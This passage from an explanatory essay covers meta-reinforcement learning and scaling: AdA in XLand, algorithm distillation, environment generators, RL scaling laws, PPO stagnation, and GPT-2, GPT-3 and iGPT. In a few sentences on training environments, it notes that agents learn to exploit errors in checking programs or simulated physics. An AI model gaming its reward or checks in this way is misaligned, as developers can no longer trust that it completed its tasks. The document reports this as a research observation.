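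On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, AdA's score on its last attempt rose with the number of attempts in over 80 percent of cases. In one hand-designed task, the player has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes ruined its chances. With more attempts, it found the right combination and then repeated it more efficiently. With eight, it scored almost as well as a copy that had trained further on the test tasks.

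### How AdA compared with people

Bauer and colleagues gave 30 hand-designed tasks to 100 people who had first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people remember tasks they have already tried, each player was given each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts at it. Median scores rose with more attempts for both AdA and the people, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few attempts.

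The slope is the most reliable part of this comparison, because the researchers measured scores relative to a version of AdA with extra training, and players complained of lag, which may have lowered their results. "Human timescale" describes only the test. Before it, the players needed 23 practice tasks, while AdA trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play.

AdA could not solve some tasks that people could. In one, Spacer Tool, the player has to use a third object to push two objects side by side, because both disappear if the player lifts or touches them. Tasks that require a tool in this way are extremely rare in XLand. AdA still failed after a person had demonstrated the solution in its first attempt, and so did the copy that had trained on the test tasks. AdA also solved some tasks that people could not, such as a fiddly assembly task where it could see all the rules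 and people probably struggled with the controls.

AdA also didn't explore more when it had more attempts. It could observe how many it had left, but it scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one or eight. A player with seven more attempts may do better to give up some reward early to explore, as the network in the eleven-armed bandit did. Bauer and colleagues were not sure whether AdA's behavior was a flaw. It may have been the best policy for these tasks, or the training setup may have discouraged giving up early reward by counting reward from every attempt and discounting later rewards.

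Other experiments link AdA's abilities closely to its training tasks. Agents trained with at most six attempts at a task stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept adapting for more than half an hour. Agents did better when they trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million, and the gain was larger for a bigger network. With varied landscapes, performance kept improving as networks grew, but when a single empty room replaced the landscapes and the number of tasks stayed the same, performance got worse beyond a certain network size.

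The last result shows why the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. XLand's $10^{40}$ tasks are combinations of four shapes, three colours and four relations (touching, being near, holding and seeing). AdA learned new combinations very well. But when a task required something almost absent from its training, such as pushing one object with another, neither the number of tasks nor a demonstration helped.

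### Imitating a learner

AdA learned to learn by earning reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, obtained similar behaviour by prediction alone. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first clumsy attempts to mastery. They then trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these records, by minimizing

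$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $n$ numbers the tasks, $a_t$ is the action that the original learner took, $o_t$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before that step, including rewards. The history has to cover several episodes because the learner's policy hardly changes within one, so a network could predict its actions by copying its recent behaviour. Across episodes the learner improves, and the network can predict its next actions accurately only by working out what an improved policy would do.

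In Dark Room, one of the test environments, an agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and must find an invisible goal. Episodes last 20 steps, so searching all 81 squares takes at least four episodes. The trained Transformer improved from episode to episode with its weights frozen, and it needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced its training data. A Transformer trained only on experts' records lacks this ability, because those records contain no learning to imitate.

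Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong in 2022 that the tasks were too alike to justify saying the Transformer had learned to do reinforcement learning. In Dark Room, only the position of the goal changes. A policy that wanders until it gets a reward and then returns to the same place would do well on every task. The Transformer might have learned only this policy, not a general method for improving policies. PPO, by contrast, can start learning to play Dota or control a robot hand without any knowledge of either.

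The bandit experiment partly answers Marks's objection. During training, rewards came mostly from odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time, and in the test they came mostly from even-numbered ones. An RL² agent did well on bandits like those in training, but the Transformer did better after the switch. This is probably because RL² learned to prefer odd arms by maximizing reward on the training tasks, while the Transformer imitated UCB, a textbook algorithm that treats all arms alike. Copying a general algorithm therefore preserved some generality that training for reward removed. But swapping the good arms in a ten-armed bandit is a small change, and Laskin and colleagues did not test the Transformer on a new kind of task. Marks's objection also applies to AdA, although its hidden rules vary far more than the position of a goal.

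### Environments as the bottleneck

In a 2020 essay, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made an argument that fits these results. Training keeps whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so an environment can produce general intelligence only if generally intelligent agents do much better in it than narrow ones, and if training can reach them through a series of small improvements. Ngo called the view that many environments meet both conditions the "easy paths hypothesis". On the opposite "hard paths" view, such environments are rare, and most training gets stuck at specialized skills.

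Procgen illustrates the first condition, since an agent can get by on memorizing 100 levels but not 10,000. XLand illustrates the second, because the agent made progress only when a program kept choosing tasks slightly beyond its current ability. The strong scaling hypothesis requires something close to easy paths. None of these experiments rules out easy paths in richer worlds than XLand, but in each of them the agents' range of abilities extended little beyond what the designers had built in.

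The computer scientist Jeff Clune had already proposed a possible solution in 2019. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search automatically for network architectures and learning algorithms, and also generate the training environments. Bauer and colleagues described AdA as combining two of these three parts, the learning algorithm and the environments. But AdA's program only selected tasks from a space that people had defined. It could not invent new kinds of objects or relations, as a reply to Ngo would require.

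*Kinetix* (2024) brought the approach closer to the original recipe by using PPO. It generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent must always make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones, but this may require walking, grasping or steering a rocket. The trained agent solved some unseen hand-designed puzzles. With further training on a difficult puzzle, it did better than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some puzzles that ordinary training could not. As in XLand, every test used the same building blocks as the training.

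More recent work uses more varied environments. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that they had used many agents' experience to discover a new rule for updating a network's weights. A rule discovered on 103 environments, including Procgen's 16 games, did better on unfamiliar benchmarks than one discovered on 57 Atari games alone. The variety improved the learning rule, but each agent still had to learn its game from scratch. Genie 3, a DeepMind model from August 2025, generates a 3D world from a written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes as a user or agent moves through it. Such a model could supply scenery that no engineer has programmed, but an agent would still need a task and a dependable reward. It could also learn to exploit errors in the generated physics, as the hide-and-seek agents exploited errors in theirs.

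Companies now buy environments for training agents built on language models. A typical environment is a working copy of an online shop, an email program or an office's software, along with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the agent completed them. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Start-ups such as Mechanize specialize in building them.

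This trade suggests that AI companies treat environments as a scarce resource, which counts against the claim that only compute is missing. Companies can buy more, but each one takes skilled labour, and a mistake in the checking program teaches the agent to exploit it. How quickly spending on environments makes agents more general depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. If practice in a simulated accounts department also makes an agent better at planning a shipment, a few hundred good environments might produce fairly broad ability. If it doesn't, developers will have to build a separate environment for each kind of work, much as OpenAI would have had to simulate each new object for its robot hand.

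## Do agents get better when the network and the batch get bigger?

Varied environments only help an agent that keeps learning from them. Language models raised expectations that larger networks would do so. By 2020, OpenAI researchers had shown that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law when fitted to data, as the network, the text and the compute grow. Reinforcement learning had no comparable result. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, with around 150 million parameters each, were among the largest networks trained mainly on reward, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Most agents were far smaller, and enlarging them often did nothing or lowered their scores.

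### Why larger networks did not help at first

A language model trains on a fixed body of text, where the correct next token is always known. An agent produces its own data, so an update that makes the policy worse also makes the next batch of data worse, and the agent may stop visiting the situations from which it could recover.

An agent's training signal is also noisy. The same action may win one game and lose the next by luck. The value function learns partly from its own predictions, as the formula for the surprise $\delta_t$ in PPO shows, so its errors feed back into its training. A larger network can fit this noise more closely.

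Agents can also lose the ability to learn, called loss of plasticity, as OpenAI Five may have done. When a network trains for a long time on shifting targets, some of its units may stop responding to any input, and its weights may grow so large that further updates barely change its output. Nikishin and colleagues tested for this on Atari games by freezing a stalled network and adding fresh weights in a way that left its current predictions unchanged. In some games the agent then began to improve again, so the old weights had been preventing improvement.

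*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) found that a standard Transformer trained on reward often did no better than a random policy. Earlier researchers had failed to get one to solve even simple bandit problems.

Each layer of a standard Transformer computes something, adds it to the layer's input and rescales the sum, a step called layer normalization. After a dozen layers, the current observation reaches the output only in a heavily altered form. Parisotto and colleagues moved the rescaling to the input of each computation, which gave the observation a direct path through the network. They also replaced the addition with a gate much like the one in an LSTM:

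$$g(x, y) = (1-z)\odot x + z \odot \hat{h}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $y$ is what the layer computed, and $\hat{h}$ is new content that combines the two. Parisotto and colleagues set the gate $z$ near 0 at the start of training, so every layer initially passes its input on almost unchanged. The agent first reacts to what it currently sees and learns to use its memory later. They think this is why the repair works, since an agent has to be able to walk before it can benefit from remembering where it has been.

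The repaired network, GTrXL, beat a three-layer LSTM trained with the same algorithm on a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world, mostly because it did better on the tasks that need memory. In another test, where a simulated robot had to discover a hidden sequence of pads and then repeat it, the LSTM didn't catch up even with twice as much training.

### Networks that did improve with size

Two DeepMind papers from January 2023 reported clear gains from larger networks. One, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, introduced DreamerV3, which learns a model that predicts what its environment will do next and trains its policy on futures generated by that model. The team tested agents with 8 to 200 million parameters on two Atari games, and the larger agents learned faster and reached higher scores.

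About 90 percent of DreamerV3's parameters belong to the predictive model, so most of the growth went into prediction and little into the policy. The agent also relied on several devices to keep training stable. One of them compresses rewards and observations with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which turns a reward of 1,000 into about 6.9. The same settings can then serve games with very different scoring systems. Hafner and colleagues tuned the settings on two benchmarks and used them unchanged on the others.

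The other paper studied AdA, the agent that learned hidden rules in XLand. Bauer and colleagues varied the size of its Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters. As it grew, the median score rose from 0.49 to about 0.65 with one attempt at a task, and from 0.77 to 0.95 with 13 attempts. On the hardest tasks, too, size helped most when the agent had many attempts.

All these agents trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones used far more compute. When Bauer and colleagues compared agents with equal compute, a Transformer of about 57 million parameters did best. However, one part of their program used more compute than necessary at large sizes, and the largest network did best when that part wasn't counted. The largest network learned almost nothing when trained from scratch. It succeeded only when it also imitated a smaller agent that had already trained, while a network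 of 23 million parameters could learn without this help.

Later work found simpler fixes for simulated robots. BRO (2024), by Michal Nauman and colleagues, enlarges the critic, the network that estimates how good each action is. SimBa (2024), by Hojoon Lee and colleagues, changes only the network's design. In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers, when most agents had between two and five. Their agents practised reaching goals and learned from the states their actions led to, without a hand-designed reward.

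| System | What grew | Changes it needed |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Whole agent, 8 to 200 million parameters | Learned model of the environment, compressed rewards and observations |
| AdA | Transformer, 6 to 265 million parameters | Imitation of a smaller agent at the largest size |
| BRO | Critic, to about 5 million parameters | Layer normalization, a penalty on large weights, periodic resets of the weights |
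| SimBa | Critic and policy networks | Rescaled observations, direct paths past each layer, layer normalization |
| 1,000-layer networks | Depth, to 1,024 layers | Direct paths past each layer, layer normalization, a smoother activation function, learning without a designed reward |

Layer normalization and direct paths recur in this table and were also central to GTrXL. Both were already common in large language models, so agents did not improve with size partly because their networks lacked parts that help any large network train. BRO's resets address the loss of plasticity, a problem more specific to reinforcement learning.

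### Scaling laws for agents

These experiments show that larger networks can help, but not how large a network should be for a given budget. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) examines that question, mostly with variants of PPO.

The researchers first needed a better measure than the game score. In StarPilot, one of the Procgen games, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. A curve of score against compute is therefore uneven for reasons unrelated to how well the agent is learning.

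Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family reaches that score. If the cheapest way to score 15 takes $10^{15}$ operations, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$, however much compute it actually used. Measured this way, performance $I$ followed

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{q}$$

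where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of steps in the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The left side plays the part of a language model's error. On the right, one term shrinks as the network grows and the other shrinks as experience grows, so enlarging only one of them eventually stops helping. The formula has essentially the same form as OpenAI's 2020 law for language models.

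If compute $C$ is proportional to $N \times E$, the best network size for a budget follows from the formula:

$$N \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}$$

An exponent of 0.5 means that the network and the amount of experience should grow equally fast. The table shows what each exponent implies for a budget 100 times larger.

| Task | Exponent | Growth of the network | Growth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 6 to 20 times | 16 to 5 times |
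| One-against-one Dota 2 | 0.76 | 33 times | 3 times |
| Labelling handwritten digits for reward | 0.66 to 0.80 | 21 to 40 times | 5 to 2.5 times |
| Language (2020 estimate) | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Language (2022 estimate) | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |

The exponents for agents cover the same range as those for language models. Hilton and colleagues warned against relying on the exact values, because they hadn't tuned the training schedule separately for each budget. The estimate for language models fell from 0.73 to 0.50 after more careful measurement, and they thought every domain might come out near 0.5 if measured carefully enough.

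The larger difference between agents and language models is in the constant in front of the power of $C$. With 0.01 petaflop/s-days of compute, the fitted curves imply a best size of about 85 million parameters for a language model, 3 million for StarPilot's easy mode and 0.8 million for one-against-one Dota. So the small networks of the 2010s were partly a reasonable choice, because agents needed more experience per parameter and a larger network would have left too little compute for collecting it.

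Hilton and colleagues suspected that delayed rewards were responsible, and tested this on the digit task, where they could control the delay. The agent saw one handwritten digit at a time and immediately earned 1 for a correct label. They made the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier actions, over a horizon of about $h$ steps. The earlier labels did not affect the reward, so this only added noise. The number of steps the agent needed to reach 99 percent accuracy grew roughly linearly with $h$, as their theory predicted. Real games also require exploration, which this task leaves out. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota than on the simplest version of the digit task.

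### Why PPO stops improving

Scaling laws help only if an agent keeps learning from the extra experience, but many agents level off far below the best possible score. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found one cause of this plateau in PPO and a way to remove it.

They treat each round of collecting data and updating the policy as a single step in a noisy search. The batch of data determines the direction of the step, and because the batch is only a sample, the direction is always partly wrong. This matters little while the policy is poor, since many directions improve it. Near a good policy, the error outweighs the remaining possible improvement, and steps of the same length keep overshooting.

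Beukman and colleagues illustrated this with a point in 50 dimensions that has to reach the centre by following a noisy slope. For noise of the size they used, one can calculate that a step size of $\eta$ eventually leaves the point at a typical distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}}$$

from the centre. With $\eta = 0.9$ the point jumps around 4.5 units away, and with $\eta = 0.1$ it gets to within about 0.5. With $\eta = 0.003$ it would end up within 0.1, but after 300 steps it has covered only about five-sixths of the way. Large steps make fast progress and then stall, while small steps need a longer run.

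In PPO, how far the policy moves in each step depends mainly on how strongly the algorithm keeps it close to a reference policy, normally the one that collected the data. Beukman and colleagues controlled this directly with a variant whose reference is a running average of past policies, which holds the policy back more the older it is. They trained agents on 512 simulated two-dimensional robots with different bodies. With a very recent reference, the agents' success rate levelled off early, even though the policy kept changing a lot in every round.

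They then took an agent that had stalled with a reference that was on average 16 weight updates old, and raised that average to 256 in the middle of training. The agent started learning again at once and caught up with agents that had trained at 256 all along. When they made the opposite change to a good agent, its performance fell to the lower plateau. Loss of plasticity can't explain the stall, because the same weights were still able to learn. Tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, did not fix the stall.

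Going over each batch more often also made the agents stall earlier when the reference constrained them only weakly. Similarly, OpenAI Five learned badly when it reused its data many times. Larger batches let agents take larger steps without stalling. Beukman and colleagues combined the two factors into a single ratio, the amount of data per unit of change in the policy. The agent stalls if the ratio is too low and learns too slowly for its budget if it is too high. The best ratio rose as they lengthened training from 100 million steps to 10 billion, so settings that look best in a short experiment can cause a long run to stall.

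The easiest way to raise the signal-to-noise ratio is to run more copies of the environment in parallel. Each round then collects more data, which reduces the noise. PPO's clip also allows roughly the same change to the policy per round regardless of the amount collected, so each change is based on more data.

PPO divides each batch into minibatches and updates the weights once per minibatch. In each round of the robot experiments, 2,048 environments ran for 256 steps each, and the resulting 524,288 steps were divided into 32 minibatches of 16,384. With eight times as many environments, one can make each minibatch eight times larger or use eight times as many minibatches. Adding minibatches while keeping their size and the learning rate fixed worked most reliably.

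Minibatch size had affected earlier comparisons of algorithms. Other researchers had tested PPO on difficult tasks for simulated robot hands and arms, using 24,576 parallel environments and minibatches of 98,304, and found that their new algorithm, SAPG, did better. When Beukman and colleagues ran the same program and changed only the minibatch size, back to 16,384, both algorithms improved and PPO closed part of the gap with SAPG.

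### A trillion steps in Kinetix

The largest test used Kinetix, the generator of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Beukman and colleagues increased the number of parallel environments from 2,048 to 1,048,576, spread over 128 GPUs. They kept the existing training method, which runs PPO on puzzles the agent solves about half the time.

With the standard settings, the agent stopped improving after about five billion steps and then got worse. With over a million environments, it was still improving at a trillion steps and solved far more of the puzzles in a fixed random sample. The gain was greatest on the puzzles with the most parts, while 65,536 environments were enough for the smallest ones. On hand-designed puzzles, the results were noisier but also improved with more environments.

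The standard setup takes about 9,500 rounds of collecting data and updating the policy to reach its first five billion steps. With a million environments, each round contains 268 million steps, so a trillion steps take only about 3,700 rounds. The better agent replaced its reference policy fewer times in total, but used 512 times as much data each time.

With a million environments, keeping the minibatch size fixed would have required 16,384 minibatches per pass. The existing program did not allow that many, and they would have left the GPUs partly idle, so Beukman and colleagues instead used 1,024 larger minibatches and multiplied the learning rate by four. A slower run with 8,192 minibatches performed about as well in the end. A run with only 32 very large minibatches did much worse, so adding environments without changing anything else would have wasted most of the hardware.

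They also tested other explanations. The large run had examined more candidate puzzles when choosing what to train on, but doing the same with 8,192 environments did not prevent the stall. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth prevented the early stall without extra hardware, but training with so few environments took too long to be practical. Keeping the policy close to an older reference policy also delayed the stall, which supports the step-size explanation.

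Beukman and colleagues tested only tasks with frequent rewards. If an agent almost never finds a reward, a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of a signal that is mostly zero, and they did not address that problem. Kinetix also suited the method because earlier agents were far from solving it.

### Predicting a larger run

Intrinsic performance is measured in compute, so Hilton and colleagues could not use it to predict how good an agent trained with more compute would be. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) solved this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* by giving agents Elo ratings, as in chess. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 levels of a single-player game and compared agents on each level, counting the one with the higher score as the winner.

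The experiments used A2C, a simple relative of PPO without the clip, to train agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival and dungeon exploration game. The agents' rating rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute beat the smaller one on about 80 percent of levels. The best batch size grew with compute, but the best learning rate hardly changed.

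Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size, measured as computation per step, grew with the budget with an exponent of 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.65 and 0.54 for StarPilot's two difficulty modes. Zheng and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each budget, so the drop would be expected if careful measurement brings the exponent close to 0.5. However, the two teams also used different algorithms.

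Zheng and colleagues fitted their curves on runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations and tested them on runs 10 and 100 times larger. At 100 times, the agents in both games fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction, so they would win about 39 percent of levels against an agent of the predicted strength. That is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, but a shortfall in both games may mean that the curves are starting to flatten. The Craftax agent scored 54.0 percent on the game's benchmark, compared with 20.6 percent for the best earlier published result, but it trained on 135 billion steps and the earlier agent on 4 billion.

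One result in Craftax did not follow the trend. A larger network did better at $10^{14}$ operations, a smaller one at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger one again at $10^{15}$. The agents first learn to fight enemies, then learn to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward, and they stop fighting because they don't need to on the first level. Zheng and colleagues think the network can reuse the capacity that went into fighting, so a small network is big enough and benefits from more data. They concluded that a single scaling law may not hold for every environment. Their largest run also used only about 0.12 petaflop/s-days, less than 1/6,000 of what OpenAI Five used, so the law is untested at the scale most relevant to the original bet.

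### How much of "just scale it" survives

In these experiments, adding compute to a standard algorithm did not reliably produce a better agent. More experience made the standard Kinetix agent worse, and AdA's largest network learned almost nothing without a teacher. But most of the fixes, such as correcting the minibatch size, require no knowledge of any particular task. This favours a weaker claim, that simple methods improve with scale once researchers have found the right general details.

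Finding these settings took years. PPO dates from 2017, and the million-environment recipe uses the same formula. More money could have paid for more experiments, which could have found the settings sooner, but Jones and Gwern did not list settings like these among the things missing in 2020.

This approach also depends on generating experience very quickly. At one step per second, a trillion steps would take over 31,000 years. Kinetix makes that many steps feasible by running its whole simulation on GPUs, but Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that running this many environments is too expensive or impossible in many settings.

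## What do GPT-2, GPT-3 and iGPT show, when none was trained by reinforcement learning?

The Kinetix agents needed up to a trillion steps in a simulator, whereas a language model needs no simulator because it trains on text that people have already written. Three OpenAI systems from 2019 and 2020 learned only by prediction. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted text, and iGPT predicted images. GPT-3 is the main evidence for the claim that scaling up a simple training method produces a model that can itself learn, so the argument depends on how far results from prediction apply to training on reward.

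### How much one token teaches

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each update makes the correct token more likely and all the others less likely. The model therefore gets a complete correction at every position in every passage.

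Reward gives an agent much less information, because it measures how well the chosen action turned out but doesn't identify the best action. Suppose an untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gets a question with a one-token answer. If the model trains by prediction, the first example shows it the answer. If it has to guess and earns a reward of 1 for being right, it will need about 50,000 guesses on average to earn its first reward. For a ten-token answer, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in $10^{47}$, so in practice it will never learn anything. But if earlier training has made each correct token 50 percent likely, one in 1,024 complete answers will be right on average, and the model can learn from reward.

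We can also count the information in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a win between equal opponents carries one bit. In Dota 2, that bit covers about 20,000 decisions. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the probabilities GPT-3 gave the words work out to an average of about 4.4 bits per word. At that rate, the roughly 1,400 words that fit into its context window carry about 6,000 bits. This kind of comparison is the basis for LeCun's description of reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake.

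These numbers overstate the difference. Much of the surprise in a text comes from unpredictable details that teach nothing general, such as a character's name. OpenAI Five also received frequent rewards for gold and kills, and DreamerV3 learns from predicting its observations as well as from reward. An agent can therefore have plenty to learn from, but most of it is not in the reward.

### GPT-2 and the tasks hidden in web pages

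In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained why predicting text might teach a model to perform tasks. They treated each pairing of a dataset with an objective as one training example for meta-learning. Machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize, but the two most ambitious attempts to train one language system on many tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs. Radford and colleagues thought it would be very hard to build enough pairs by hand. Developers who build environments for training agents face much the same problem.

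Radford and colleagues looked for tasks that people had already written down. One web page in their data contains a French question, followed by "or" and its English translation. A model that can translate will predict the English words better than one that can't. Because the answers are part of the text, a model with the lowest possible error on the whole text also has the lowest possible error on the answers. This holds only for a perfect predictor, and they noted that the open question was whether training could get close enough in practice. Their early experiments suggested that learning this way was much slower than training on labelled tasks.

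For training data, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes net of downvotes, about 8 million documents in all. They trained Transformers of four sizes. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested it on tasks without any further training:

- **Questions about a passage.** GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale where humans score 89. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on over 127,000 examples. But it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.
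- **Summaries.** When the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 wrote something like a summary. By the standard measure, these summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the hint, the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0.
- **Translation from French.** It scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. The researchers had tried to remove all pages in other languages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.
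- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1 percent correctly. The smallest model did no better than 1 percent, the score for always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

Radford and colleagues said that GPT-2's performance was far from usable. The important result was that scores on very different tasks rose with the size of the model.

### GPT-3 across eight sizes

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, followed that trend. GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and used 300 billion tokens for each of the eight. Every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and computing the update triples the work, so the largest model needed $6 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 300 \times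 10^9$, or about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which equals the 3,640 petaflop/s-days mentioned earlier.

Brown and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In the zero-shot setting, the input contains an instruction or a question but no solved examples. In the one-shot setting it also contains one solved example, and in the few-shot setting as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The weights don't change in any of these settings. They described pretraining as the outer loop of meta-learning and called the inner loop "in-context learning".

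The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Parameters | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| 760 million | 16 | 14 | 21 | 27 |
| 1.3 billion | 28 | 20 | 27 | 32 |
| 2.7 billion | 55 | 31 | 36 | 42 |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 39 | 44 | 52 |
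| 13 billion | 268 | 42 | 51 | 58 |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 64 | 68 | 71 |

The few-shot score of 71 was higher than that of any earlier system, including those trained specifically on such questions and able to look things up.

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, and Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are better meta-learners. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 43 to 22 percent but raised GPT-3's from 76 to 86. TriviaQA fits the claim less well. The advantage from examples was largest for the 13-billion-parameter model (16 points) and fell to 7 points for GPT-3, perhaps because solved questions can show a model how to answer without supplying the facts it lacks.

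Arithmetic is the best-known case of a sudden gain. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds in plain English and counted only exact answers. With examples in its input, GPT-3 solved 100 percent of two-digit additions, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 25 percent of four-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10 percent of the time.

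GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems, in two common notations, and found only 17. Its mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as forgetting to carry a 1. On four-digit addition, its accuracy rose from 4 percent with no examples to 14 percent with one and 25.5 percent with many. The 13-billion-parameter model failed even when given the same kinds of examples, so they helped only when pretraining had prepared the model to use them.

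A workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), recorded that participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from more parameters and more data. Several expected still larger models to be even better at learning new skills from a few examples. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a LessWrong post, was more cautious. It fitted trends to GPT-3's benchmark scores by eye and concluded that about half would not improve much with size, though it warned that extrapolating from eight points was dangerous. One of the tests that seemed to be levelling off was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best ending to a short text. GPT-3 scored 79 percent on it, and humans scored 96. In 2023, OpenAI reported 95 percent for GPT-4.

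### The same recipe on pixels

If simple prediction at scale is a general recipe, it should also work on data other than text. *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) tested this on images. Its model, iGPT, used GPT-2's design almost unchanged. It processed an image row by row as a sequence of pixels, predicting each pixel from the ones before it. The network had no built-in information about which pixels lie above or below each other.

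Chen and colleagues limited the computation needed for attention by shrinking the images to 32 by 32, 48 by 48 or 64 by 64 pixels. They also reduced the colours to a palette of 512, so each pixel took one token instead of three. The largest images were therefore 4,096 tokens long, twice GPT-3's context window.

Researchers tested what iGPT had learned by freezing its weights and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the object in an image from the network's internal activity. If a linear probe does well, the network has already learned to separate categories such as cats and lorries without being given labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a probe on the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 96.3 percent of the time. A conventional image network trained on more than a million labelled pictures reached 94 percent.

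On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the probe's accuracy rose with the size of the network, from 41.9 percent at 76 million parameters to 54.5 percent at 455 million and 60.3 percent at 1.4 billion, all on 32-by-32 images. A 6.8-billion-parameter model trained on 64-by-64 images reached 72.0 percent. The strongest competitor, SimCLR, reached 76.5 percent with 375 million parameters. SimCLR also learned without labels, but it used full-resolution images and a method that people had designed for images.

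iGPT was an expensive way to get there. A small version of SimCLR with 24 million parameters beat the 6.8-billion model when both probes used a similar number of features, 69.3 percent to 68.7. Chen and colleagues used up to 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. In its blog post on the project, OpenAI estimated that the 1.4-billion model had taken about 2,500 GPU-days, compared with about 70 for a conventional network of similar quality.

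iGPT's best features were in the middle of the network. On CIFAR-10, probing the last layer rather than the best one lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggested that the first half of the network builds a general representation of the image and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel. Models that predicted pixels better also had better features. Learning to predict pixels therefore gave the network features useful for classifying images, a task it had not been trained on, much as learning to predict text had helped with other language tasks.

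iGPT provides no evidence about learning to learn, because Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on top of the network and did not test whether it could pick up a new task from examples in its input. Photographs don't usually contain a question and its answer, and nothing in the pretraining data would have given iGPT examples of tasks.

### From prediction to reward

In 2020, the argument from these results to reinforcement learning ran roughly as follows:

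1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text.
2. GPT-3 nevertheless learned new tasks from examples, and better than smaller models did.
3. So the ability to learn came from scale and varied data, not from a method designed to produce it.
4. Other simple methods, such as PPO, should therefore gain the same ability when they have enough of both.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* drew this conclusion, and also cited agents trained on thousands of Procgen levels.

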